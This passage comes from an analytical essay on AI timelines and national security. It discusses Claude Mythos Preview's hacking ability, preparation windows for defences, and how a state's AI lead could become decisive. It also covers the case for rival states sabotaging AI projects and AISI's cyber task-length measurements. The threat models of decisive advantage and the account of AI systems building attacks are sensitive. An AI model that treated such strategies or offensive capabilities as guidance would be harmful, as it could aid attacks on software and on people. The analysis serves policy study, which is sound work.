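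The end of the window did not bring immediate disaster. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes about open models, argued in early autumn that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked in April. He expected more incidents, but no sudden change in the kind of harm. After "Black October", a rush of disclosures of critical flaws in widely used software, he largely kept to this view in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), but admitted he was nervous about it. An attacker with a working exploit must still get it to a victim and profit from it, so harm may build up over months after the capability appears.

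### Where the argument is weakest

Toner names several conditions under which her strategy could fail, and events in 2026 came close to some of them.

A new technique might suddenly improve models that people already have, closing the window without any new release. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2. Z.ai attributed the gains to post-training, the further training that developers give a base model. The weights of GLM-5.2 had been public since 16 June. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had rated that model's hacking ability as similar to that of a closed model from February. This was a mild case because Z.ai did the extra training itself, but in principle another group with enough skill and computing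 power could have done something similar in secret. Testers who want to know how much time is left must therefore try to improve a released model as well as measure it.

Several threats might also arrive together. The time margin treats each defence separately, but the same people may have to build all of them. Suppose two threats will arrive in three years and each defence takes a team two years. Either defence alone would have a margin of +1 year. If one team must build both in turn, it finishes the second after four years, which leaves that defence a margin of −1 year. Something like this may be happening now. *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in early December 2026, three American government bodies and eight technology companies responded to new advances in codebreaking by urging a rapid move to post-quantum encryption, which is meant to withstand quantum computers. In many organisations,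 this work will fall to security staff who are still dealing with October's flaws.

The most serious difficulty arises when a defence takes longer to put in place than any plausible window allows. Replacing encryption can take many years, and Ee and Kraprayoon note that computer chips with built-in flaws can stay in service for decades. Institutions add further delays. Bernardi and colleagues recall that societies took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood. A few months' warning is of little use for such work, so the state must either begin on a forecast, long before the demonstration, or rely on quicker measures that limit the damage. The case for restricting access is also strongest here, because each extra year of delay is worth more when the alternative is no defence at all.

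Some researchers would release a model only when the defences against it are ready. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) sets its risk threshold at the level of danger society can absorb at the time of release. A model that is too dangerous to publish this year could therefore be acceptable in three years, once the defences exist. Applying the rule would require a measure of how well a society can cope, which the *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) attempts to provide. Every developer capable of building such a model would also have to wait for the result.

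## The view that a rival's lead creates a deadline for action

A government finds it hardest to wait when it thinks a rival is about to take the lead. Toner's countdown ends when too many people have a dangerous ability, but other strategists worry more about an earlier period, when only one state has it and could use it to overpower the rest. For a state that expects to fall behind, the deadline is the last day it can prevent the rival's lead, by negotiation or by force.

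*Counter-considerations on AI arms races* recounts that the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in 2014 for a lead big enough to allow "complete world domination". Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could wreck a rival's infrastructure or defeat its army but would still have to fear the rival's nuclear weapons, while a state with a "strategic monopoly" would not. The case for acting before a rival gains its lead is much stronger if that lead would be a monopoly, because the losing state would have nothing left to bargain with.

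### How a short lead could become decisive

In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Pimpale traces much of the idea's influence on AI policy to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. His essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) found many readers in American technology firms and government. According to Buteau's summary, *Situational Awareness Is the AI Acceleration Thesis in One Place*, Aschenbrenner predicts that AI models will do serious AI research by about 2027 and then improve AI until it reaches superintelligence, meaning that it is vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual work. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, the part of the series about military power, he argues that billions of such systems could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade.

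Aschenbrenner compares a lead in superintelligence to the American-led coalition's technological lead in the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the coalition's weapons were 20 to 30 years more advanced. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 3,000 or more. Aschenbrenner thinks that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, even against a nuclear power, because the leader could find its rival's submarines and build thousands of interceptors for every missile. If AI improved fast enough, a lead of months might be enough.

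A lead of three years turns into one of thirty only if research goes much faster. Suppose the leader's military research runs at s times the old pace, while its rival's stays at the old pace for another L years. The leader then ends up ahead by

L × (s − 1) years of ordinary progress.

If s is 10, a three-year lead gives a 27-year advantage, about what the coalition had. But if half the work doesn't speed up, as in the earlier example of undersea sensors, research as a whole goes only 1.8 times faster and the same lead gives an advantage of about two and a half years. The leader would have to stay ahead for about 24 years to gain a 20-year advantage. Aschenbrenner concedes that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction could slow progress, but he believes a decisive advantage would not require "godlike" advances.

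He concludes that the United States must stay well ahead, partly so that it can slow down for safety at critical moments. He expects any treaty to be unstable, because each side would fear that the other was about to race ahead. In a May 2026 policy paper, which Backer (2026) quotes, Anthropic made a similar case for keeping a lead over China. Both arguments are meant for the leading country, but a Chinese official who found them convincing would have a reason to stop the United States before it secured its lead.

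### What the trailing state might do

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month scenario that follows both the leading and the trailing country. It concludes that, without a deal, the trailing country may go to war rather than accept "effective surrender".

In the scenario, Chinese spies steal the parameters of the leading American model in February 2027. The president orders cyberattacks on China's main AI project, but they do little damage because China has moved 40 per cent of its AI computing to a single site cut off from outside networks. Both countries move forces around Taiwan. By August, China is only two months behind, but American AI speeds up AI research 25 times and Chinese AI 10 times, so the gap is likely to grow. The White House asks the Pentagon for a plan to strike Chinese data centres. Hawks in Beijing want to act against Taiwan, which makes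 more than 80 per cent of America's AI chips. Chinese approaches about a treaty produce no agreement.

Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, told the podcast AXRP in 2026 that he and his co-authors had tried to make the broad course of events the most likely one, but had to fill in many details that were individually improbable. The failed cyberattack is therefore better read as an example of how sabotage could go wrong than as a prediction. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, published on Astral Codex Ten, co-author Scott Alexander agrees that a state about to come second has a strong incentive to prevent it, but thinks that if everyone saw this in advance, they might make a deal.

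Hendrycks and colleagues think the same incentive could keep the peace, because no power will bid for monopoly if it expects its rivals to sabotage the attempt. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and believe it already describes relations between the leading AI powers. A state could begin by spying on a rival's project. It could then use insiders or hackers to secretly spoil a model's training, openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply, or, as a last resort, bomb the building.

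They point out that people have considered such measures before. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. But the United States attacked neither country, and both built nuclear arsenals. The precedents show that governments and their advisers feel pressure to act before a deadline, but that a state may let the deadline pass.

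All three works were written in the United States, and their accounts of Chinese reasoning are guesses. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 as though Beijing had yet to "wake up" to the most advanced AI. A government has no deadline if it does not expect superintelligence, and a much later one if it expects to catch up.

### How the predicted dates have moved

In *AI 2027*, a fictional American company builds a superhuman AI researcher in August 2027 and superintelligence in December. Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues chose 2027 because they thought it the single most likely year, but their medians, the dates by which they thought such AI had a 50 per cent chance of arriving, were later. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives medians for AI that is better than top experts at virtually every task. In April 2025, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and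 Eli Lifland's was 2031. By January 2026, they were December 2030 and early 2035. Several newspapers exaggerated the delay by comparing the old most likely year with the new medians.

The forecast dates then began to move earlier again. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated in February that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, and in July they raised this to about 75 per cent. In April, Kokotajlo's median forecast for when programming would be automated at a leading AI company moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

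The largest change came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) said in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They mean a system more useful to a company than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had put the chance of such a system before 2029 at only 50 per cent. The group also put the chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35 and 65 per cent. Aschenbrenner's date of about 2027 is again close to theirs.

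Lifland and colleagues' main new evidence was an estimate by METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models. METR studied Anthropic for 11 weeks and found that the company's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. METR guessed that AI now accounts for about 80 per cent of the 0.9 increase, so AI alone would make progress about 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.7 times as fast. Lifland and colleagues calculate that this is five months ahead of the scenario.

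METR's figure of 1.9 could range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on assumptions about how hard the tests are, which would put AI's own effect between about 1.1 and 2.5. METR concluded that faster growth in computing power could not explain the change, but removed the detailed evidence for this from the public version.

Other forecasters give later dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, reports that prediction markets and models based on computing power centre on the 2030s. The latest large survey of AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task. Sarma and colleagues wrote in early 2026, before METR's estimate, but they found that people in the same organisation often disagreed widely when looking at the same data.

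If a state had used Kokotajlo's median as its deadline, that deadline would have moved about two and a half years later between April 2025 and January 2026, then most of the way back by November. The state could have revised its plans after each change, but not reversed an attack it had already launched. The median is also a forecast of when an AI will be able to do AI research. A military advantage would come later, after that AI had designed weapons and somebody had built them.

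### Gradual, abrupt and narrow gains

How much a small lead matters depends on how AI's military value grows. Pruet and colleagues describe two limiting cases. In one, AI improves gradually as a country devotes more resources to it, so a state slightly behind in AI is only slightly weaker. In the other, AI's abilities jump once resources reach a certain level, and a state a few months behind may suddenly face an opponent it cannot resist.

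Military planning could produce a jump of this kind, because looking one decision further ahead can make a large difference. Some attractive moves are traps whose bad consequences appear only several decisions later. If they appear at the tenth decision, a planner who can look nine decisions ahead misses the trap, while one who can look ten ahead avoids it and can set the same trap for others.

Pruet and colleagues place "spiky" AI, which has extraordinary ability in a narrow area, between these cases. Their example is cybersecurity, and Claude Mythos Preview fits it well. The danger depends on the area, since an advantage in hacking could do a rival great harm and still leave its nuclear weapons usable, whereas an advantage in finding submarines would threaten the weapons themselves. But Pruet and colleagues observe that the abilities of frontier models have tended to improve together, so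 a rival may see a lead in one area as a warning of leads in others.

### When attacking would pay

Pruet and colleagues consider two countries. The leader can race ahead or agree to keep rough parity, and the other, which can never catch up, can attack the leader's AI programme or wait. Let p be the probability that the leader gains a decisive advantage if nobody interferes, L the loss to the trailing state if that happens, and C the cost of attacking. If an attack would certainly remove the danger, the trailing state gains by attacking only if

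p × L > C.

The numbers in this table are illustrative.

| | Gradual gains | Abrupt gains |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a decisive lead (p) | 5 per cent | 40 per cent |
| Loss if it happens (L) | 100 | 100 |
| Expected loss from waiting (p × L) | 5 | 40 |
| Cost of attacking (C) | 20 | 20 |
| Better choice | Wait | Attack |

The answer changes when p passes 20 per cent. Forecasters who disagree by twenty years about when such AI will arrive could easily put p above or below that threshold for a given decade.

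In the table, the state must decide now. Suppose instead that in a year it will know whether the rival's lead is going to be decisive, and can still attack then with the same loss. In the abrupt case, there is only a 40 per cent chance that it will need to attack, so waiting has an expected loss of 0.4 × 20 = 8, compared with 20 for attacking today. Waiting is now much better, although the rival is just as dangerous. This is why Pruet and colleagues think that a state's belief that it has time to respond can itself be stabilising.

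Progress that nobody outside can see weakens that belief. Important military research used to need many people and a lot of money, which gave rivals some warning. Pruet and colleagues ask whether AI could make significant discoveries inside a data centre with few outward signs. Let h be the chance that a rival on course for a decisive lead reaches it unseen during the year of waiting. The expected cost of waiting becomes

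0.4 × (100h + 20(1 − h)) = 8 + 32h.

This exceeds 20 when h is above 37.5 per cent, and the state then does better to attack at once. The leader can therefore make itself safer without giving up any of its lead, by showing its rival enough to keep h low.

### Whether sabotage would work

States can deter a bid for monopoly only if they can recognise one. METR had access to Anthropic's internal data and staff, and still gave a range of 1.5 to 2.8 around its main estimate. A foreign intelligence agency would have to assess a project whose staff were trying to hide it, and judge what its AI could do in a war. American analysts misjudged when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb, even though the programme needed tons of uranium and calcium.

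Hendrycks and colleagues reply that AI companies are easy to spy on, because one unknown flaw in a phone or in office messaging software would expose most of them. They also expect states to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. AI inspectors might one day examine a site's code and report only whether it was building a forbidden model, an idea they call "speculative but increasingly plausible". Inspection is the better answer because it would let the leading state prove its restraint, which a rival could only guess at from spying. But inspectors would still need an agreed definition of a forbidden model.

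Sabotage may also gain very little time. Bombing a data centre does not destroy what its researchers know or copies of a model kept elsewhere. If an attack reduced p only from 40 to 30 per cent, it would prevent an expected loss of 10 but cause a loss of 20. For a country that can never catch up, a delay is useful only if the country can do something with the extra time, such as negotiate.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a leader could not easily protect itself against repeated attacks. Building a data centre underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and rivals could sabotage it during construction. This is a good argument about very large sites, but it would be weaker if a decisive model could be trained with less computing power or in many places at once.

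A trailing state might prefer theft to sabotage, because stealing the leader's model narrows the gap and sabotage only postpones it. China steals the model in *AI 2027*, and Lifland and colleagues think that it could probably steal the method for training a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the model too. Aschenbrenner wants American laboratories to become much more secure, which would protect the lead but also leave a rival with fewer alternatives to attacking.

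The most serious objection is that sabotage could start a war. The table's figure of 20 for attacking assumes a limited response. A one-in-ten chance of a war rated at 300 on the same scale would add 30, bringing the total to 50 and making waiting the better choice even in the abrupt case. To reduce the risk, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states agree in advance what each kind of attack means, build data centres far from cities, and rely on cyberattacks as much as possible.

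Two of their recommendations conflict. They say that deterrence works only if each side knows that the other is ready to attack, so that nobody misreads an incident. But they also value cyberattacks that leave few signs, because training often fails unpredictably, so a victim may not suspect sabotage. An attack that looks like an accident sends no warning, and once states expect such attacks, a real accident may look like sabotage. Nuclear deterrence avoids much of this problem because a nuclear explosion is hard to mistake for anything else, and a state can wait for one before retaliating.

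Finally, a lead might never become decisive. Pruet and colleagues found no consensus among national security experts on how AI will affect stability. They cite two RAND studies, on the race to advanced AI (2025) and on future warfare (2026), that consider several possibilities. Neutralising a rival's nuclear weapons would take enormous numbers of sensors, interceptors and drones. An AI lead of a few months is unlikely to be enough unless the leader can also build factories in months or disable the weapons with software alone.

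## The view that a new capability changes the calendar little

Sceptics think one new AI model seldom changes a country's position within months, though strategists who fear a rival's lead assume such an advance can. Some sceptics say AI has been improving steadily and only public attention jumped. Others say armies, hospitals and companies take years to put a new capability to use, however good it is. Still others say the companies that sell the models and the officials who want new powers benefit from alarm. A person can accept any one of these claims and reject the rest, and each claim has different consequences for a state's plans.

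### A steady trend with a sudden result

Chris Meserole (2026) told a US House subcommittee in June, in testimony titled *The AI Security Landscape*, that Claude Mythos Preview was not a sudden jump. Meserole directs the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, OpenAI and four other large companies support. He cited a forecast from early 2025 that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, would rise from about 60 per cent to 87 per cent by early 2026. The leading models scored about 80 per cent at the start of 2026, and Mythos scored 93 per cent in April.

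The forecast was good, but it is weak evidence that capability did not jump, because a score capped at 100 per cent has little room to show a jump. The change looks larger when measured by failures. The leading models failed about 20 per cent of the tasks at the start of the year, and Mythos failed 7 per cent, roughly half the 13 per cent that the forecast implied. The test also measures software engineering skill, which is only part of what an attacker needs.

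Meserole also pointed to flaws in real programs that their makers had not known about. An AI system found one in the summer of 2024, researchers at Berkeley found 15 with AI in the spring of 2025, and Google's system had found about 20 by August. Anthropic reported thousands in April 2026. These totals depend heavily on how much code people search and how much they spend, but going from about 20 to thousands in eight months does not look much like a smooth trend.

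Anthropic, a member of Meserole's forum, described the same model as "a substantial leap". Both descriptions may be right, because an attack usually needs several steps to succeed in a row. If a model completes each step with probability q, it completes an attack of n steps with probability qⁿ. The table uses ten steps and assumes that the model cannot retry a failed step.

| Success at each step | Success over all ten steps |
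|---|---|
| 60 per cent | 0.6 per cent |
| 70 per cent | 2.8 per cent |
| 80 per cent | 10.7 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 34.9 per cent |
| 95 per cent | 59.9 per cent |

As reliability at each step rises from 80 to 90 per cent, the chance of finishing the attack more than triples. Something like this may have happened with Mythos. When the internet company Cloudflare ran other frontier models through the same set-up, the models found a fair number of the same flaws but stopped before combining them into a working attack. Anthropic's previous best model produced two usable attacks on the Firefox browser and Mythos produced 181, according to *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website.

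Even a smooth trend crosses a given threshold on some date. A state that had extrapolated the trend and planned for that date would have no reason to change its plans when it came. Meserole thinks few officials had done this. He told the subcommittee that their awareness of the trend was low and that their surprise should be "a wake-up call". The officials were in much the same position as the US government after the Soviet atomic test of 1949. Fox, in *5 Takes on Mythos*, adds that anyone who calls a capability old because another model had it four months earlier is describing how fast AI is moving.

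### Whether cheaper models could do the same

A stronger version of the sceptics' case is that Mythos did nothing special. Many of them cited *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, an April study by Stanislav Fort, who founded AISLE, a company that uses AI to find and repair software flaws. Fort took two flaws from Anthropic's announcement and showed the relevant code to eight small or cheap models, most of them open-weight. All eight recognised the flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens (the fragments of text that models process). Only one fully explained the subtler flaw in another system, OpenBSD, though a second came close.

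Fort gave the models a good deal of help. A large program may have hundreds of thousands of files, but he gave them only the function that contained the flaw. He explained its context, including which value came from outside the machine. For OpenBSD, he also told them to consider what happens when a sequence number grows so large that it wraps around, which is central to that flaw. He did not let them run code or build an attack. Fort discloses all this and calls the results an upper bound on what the models would find by themselves.

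The models also raised false alarms. After a reader pointed this out, Fort showed six of them a repaired version of the FreeBSD code three times each. One always recognised that it was safe, and three never did. False alarms matter much more in a search than in a test on a single function. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, five of them flawed, and a model flags all five and 10 per cent of the sound ones. The user must then sort through about 1,000 false alarms to find the five real flaws.

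Semgrep, a company that makes code-scanning tools, repeated the exercise but gave the models less help. In its *Needles and haystacks* (2026), five models, three of them leading closed ones, each had eight attempts at finding the same two flaws in a whole file. None found either flaw reliably. When Semgrep showed them only the right function, without the hints, the three closed models recognised the general nature of the FreeBSD flaw every time, but full explanations of the OpenBSD flaw remained rare. One model described the OpenBSD flaw correctly but concluded that the code was safe.

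In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, David and Gervais (2026) tested whether three models could find six of the flaws that Anthropic had publicised. They gave the models the right files and tools for reading them, and the models succeeded in six of 54 attempts. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded once in 18 attempts, and Kimi K2, an open-weight model that had done well in Fort's study, never succeeded. The models often settled early on another plausible flaw in the same file and missed the real one.

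Older models could often recognise a flaw when it was pointed out to them, but they seldom found it in a larger body of code. Mythos seems to have been furthest ahead in turning flaws into attacks, which Fort did not test. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a review by a professional penetration tester (someone companies pay to break into their systems), compares results on ExploitBench, a test in which models try to attack known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. Mythos took full control in 16 to 18 of 41 cases, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in one or two.

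Mythos did not lead on every test. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* compares how well models find a type of website flaw that lets one user open another's records. Mythos ranked 15th of 17 by share of flaws found, behind an open-weight model that cost $4.29 a run. Semgrep scored Mythos by a different method from the others, so the exact ranking means little.

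The more capable cheap models are, the less time defenders have to prepare. If Fort had been entirely right and cheap models could already do everything Mythos did, a sceptic would say that nothing new happened in April, that the world had been living with this capability for months, and that no plan needed to change. But if anyone could download the capability in December 2025, adversaries had it four months before Anthropic's announcement. The preparation window was then minus four months, and a defence that takes two years to put in place, if started at the announcement, would arrive two years and four months late.

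The same finding justifies calm only if something other than ability is holding attackers back. Perhaps few people want to attack, or attackers rarely gain much. That may be true, but testing models cannot establish this. Fort drew the more urgent conclusion and told defenders to start building their systems now.

Part of this dispute is now out of date. By August, attackers could download GLM-5.3, a model that could build working attacks. The same month, *Neuro-Symbolic Proof-of-Vulnerability Generation with Open-Weight Models* (2026) described a system, built entirely from open-weight models, that had found five previously unreported flaws in four programs. Three were memory leaks, which are usually among the less serious kinds of flaw.

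### Slow adoption by both sides

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that even a capability everybody has may take decades to change much. They separate the invention of new AI methods from the development of products and from diffusion, the spread of those products through society. Methods can improve suddenly, but product development and diffusion depend on how fast people and organisations change.

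The main precedent for this view is electricity. Factories gained little from electric power for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, because owners first had to rebuild their factories around production lines and retrain workers. Proponents see similar signs with AI. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5 per cent of working hours.

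The essay explicitly leaves out military AI, but Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the US Navy, made a similar argument about armed forces in an interview with Pruet and colleagues. He said AI's effect on the military depends mainly on "the assimilation process", and compared a force that cannot absorb the technology to a guest at a feast whose jaw is wired shut.

This is a good reason to doubt that a rival's new model will quickly make its army stronger. It is a poor reason to postpone defences, because defenders must assimilate technology too. Let w be the time until an adversary can obtain a capability, and a the time it takes to learn to use it. Let b be the time needed to develop a defence, and d the time the defender's institutions take to adopt it. Then

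time margin = (w + a) − (b + d).

Slow adoption helps a defender only if the attacker adopts even more slowly. Suppose the adversary can obtain the capability in two years and the defence takes three years to develop. If both sides then need four years for adoption, the margin is 6 − 7 = −1 year, the same as if both adopted instantly. If the attacker is a criminal gang that can use the capability at once, the margin is 2 − 7 = −5 years.

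Kapoor and Narayanan conceded in 2026 that attackers such as criminals can cause harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption, so their argument for staying calm about misuse depends on the balance between attack and defence. Meserole testified that groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea have already used AI agents at several stages of their attacks, and that criminals with little skill have sold ransomware written by AI.

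The history of software partly supports both sides. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that in the early years of the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. Defenders later gained the advantage in some areas with tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to see what breaks it. Attackers could download the same tools, but defenders benefited more because they had deeper access to their own systems. A planner would still want to know how long this shift took and how much damage attackers did in the meantime.

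AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six theses, the first of which is that AI will diffuse slowly. It also disputes the thesis that nobody should prepare for risks that are not immediate enough. This second objection holds even if diffusion is slow, because a delay of 20 or 30 years is well within the service life of a Columbia-class submarine.

### Who gains from alarm

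O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, criticises technology leaders who present godlike AI as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe. Governments can use the same language. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, notes that President Trump told the United Nations in September that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins, and argues that such terms misdirect public concern and derail lawmaking. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, wrote in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) that the hype about Mythos had been "primarily marketing".

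Someone who gains from a claim may still be right. Fox doubts that a company in fierce competition would spend more than a billion dollars training a model and then refuse to sell it just to create excitement. This argument is somewhat persuasive, although Anthropic gave the model to about 50 organisations, and exclusivity can be good advertising.

The sceptics have interests as well. AISLE benefits if customers believe that the system around a model matters more than the model. Schneier called Mythos marketing hype and cited Fort's study as his main evidence. He advises AISLE, according to the penetration tester's review. The companies behind the Frontier Model Forum may not want Congress to think it faces an emergency. Almost everyone with detailed knowledge of these models has an interest of some kind, so an interest alone is not a reason to dismiss their evidence.

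Anthropic is an interested party, and *Mythos and Cybersecurity* criticises it for publishing its successes without saying how often the model had flagged sound code as flawed. Anthropic said it could not give details of most flaws because more than 99 per cent were still unrepaired. That was a good reason to withhold them, but it meant outsiders could not check its claims while governments were deciding how to respond.

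At its developer conference in May, Google said that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues examined the claim in their newsletter, also called *AI as Normal Technology*. They pointed out that the prompt ran to many thousands of lines, and that Google had released neither the code nor the records of the work. But they thought such demonstrations should not be dismissed as hype, since this one added to the evidence that agents can work alone for long periods. They wanted independent evaluators to run similar tests with better methods.

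### The burden of proof

A government might accept that Mythos was a real advance and still wonder whether it justifies emergency measures. The journalist Derek Thompson has argued that AI is abnormal enough that governments have to stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) replied in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that such measures carry a heavy burden of proof.

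They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it restricts people because of harms nobody has yet demonstrated, falls on companies whose products might be misused rather than on the people who misuse them, and relies on emergency powers instead of ordinary lawmaking. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger its justification must be. They regard voluntary testing before release as fairly mild and export controls on chips as modest. Licences for models and bans on open weights would need much more evidence.

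They cite earlier attempts at restriction to explain why they are wary. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, the first draft of a Senate bill would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet. The American government also restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials later lifted the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. If the government had succeeded, it would have weakened a defence that people now rely on.

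Like Toner, Kapoor and Narayanan expect attempts to stop a capability from spreading to become ever more intrusive, first restricting open models, then access to closed ones, and perhaps eventually the movement of researchers. This is a strong objection to a permanent ban but a weaker one to a short delay that lets defenders prepare, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access might help in the short run.

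If a government waits for proof of harm before building a defence that takes years, the defence will come too late. Kapoor and Narayanan avoid much of this problem by requiring such proof for restrictions but not for resilience, meaning a society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm. They would have governments pay for AI-assisted security testing in schools, hospitals and power grids, reward people who report flaws, and improve the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. These measures help whether or not the threat comes from AI, so governments don't need to prove an AI threat before adopting them.

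In their 2025 essay they also rejected the usual way of meeting a burden of proof, which is to multiply the probability of a disaster by the harm it would do. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from millions of earlier ones, but there is no such record for AI catastrophes, and experts' guesses often differ by orders of magnitude. On this view, a trailing state could not justify an attack by putting the chance of its rival gaining a decisive lead at 40 per cent, because nobody has good grounds for choosing that figure over 4 per cent. This is a useful warning about irreversible acts, but a ministry must still decide whether to begin replacing its software this year or in five years, and either choice implies some view of the odds.

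Kapoor and Narayanan would start building defences now. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* explains that "normal" does not mean predictable, and warns institutions against "the false comfort of prediction". They therefore largely agree with Toner about building defences, and disagree mainly about how long to restrict access. They acknowledge the weak point in their plan, which is that resilience needs new laws, money and cooperation among many agencies, and they describe the American government's record so far as underwhelming. They expect harsher and less effective restrictions to follow if governments fail to build resilience.

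### Observations that would favour each side

Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, notes that people who expect imminent superintelligence make two claims, one about where AI is heading and one about the speed and scale of the change. Many sceptics accept the first claim. Meserole expects the trend to continue, and Stenberg expects AI tools to find more flaws as they improve. The disagreement is about speed and scale, so the useful evidence is dates and quantities.

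The trend claim would be stronger if forecasters published estimates of how well the next models will build attacks, and the models then scored within the predicted range. An accurate forecast of software engineering scores is only indirect evidence. Fox, who took Anthropic's warning seriously, publicly estimated that open-weight models would probably need one to two years to match Mythos, but GLM-5.3 took less than five months.

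Results from real software are mixed. Stenberg expected a long list of flaws when he had Mythos run on curl. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, but his team accepted only one, of low severity. Firefox's developers, by contrast, fixed 423 security flaws in April, and Mythos accounted for 271 of them, according to the penetration tester's review. The tester concludes that the review's favourable judgement of Mythos would need revisiting if many more projects reported results like curl's.

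But curl's result should not reassure everyone. The project is much smaller than a browser, and its developers had already made between 200 and 300 repairs over the previous eight to ten months because of other AI tools, so Mythos changed little for them. Stenberg warns that projects that do not use such tools give attackers time to find the flaws first.

The adoption claim would look much stronger if criminals had GLM-5.3 for a year or two, hospitals and small water companies stayed as poorly protected as they are now, and losses from attacks still did not rise, but the weights came out only four months ago. A rise in successful attacks on small, badly defended organisations would count against the sceptics, because Meserole expects such organisations to become worth attacking once AI does most of the work of an attack. Low losses would be harder to interpret if those organisations had repaired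 their systems, since the repairs might have stopped a real threat.

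## How long the preparation window lasts in cybersecurity

Dates and quantities are easier to get in cybersecurity than in biology or undersea warfare because testers can let a model attack a simulated network, rebuild the network and repeat the attack the same day. The British institute AISI has tracked the hacking ability of frontier models since 2023. Its measurements and the 2026 model releases allow a rough estimate of how long the window that opened with Claude Mythos Preview lasted, which can be compared with the time defenders needed to repair their software.

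### Measuring skill in hours of expert work

A model's task-length horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains how the institute estimates it. Testers give the model a set of self-contained problems in which it must find and exploit a weakness in a target, for example by attacking a website or working out what a compiled program does. They timed human experts on more than a third of the problems and used experts' estimates for the rest. From the model's results, they calculate the length of task at which it would succeed 80 per cent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025, that length was 16 minutes.

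AISI then fits a curve to the best models at each date. In November 2025, it estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it put the doubling time since late 2024 at 4.7 months. A horizon that doubles every 8 months grows almost threefold in a year, while one that doubles every 4.7 months grows almost sixfold. Leaving out any one model moves the newer estimate only between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR's separate tests of software engineering give a doubling time of 4.2 months.

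In April, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed well above both trends, but the test had too few hard problems to measure how far above. Its longest problem takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. AISI says it is too early to know whether the two models are an isolated break from the trends or the start of a faster one.

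AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, which keeps results comparable over the years but understates what the models can do. Without the limit, recent models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. If every estimate of how long a task takes humans were double the true time, every horizon would also be doubled, but the doubling time would stay the same. The doubling time would be wrong only if the percentage error grew with the length of the task, which it might, because AISI has few human timings for its six longest problems.

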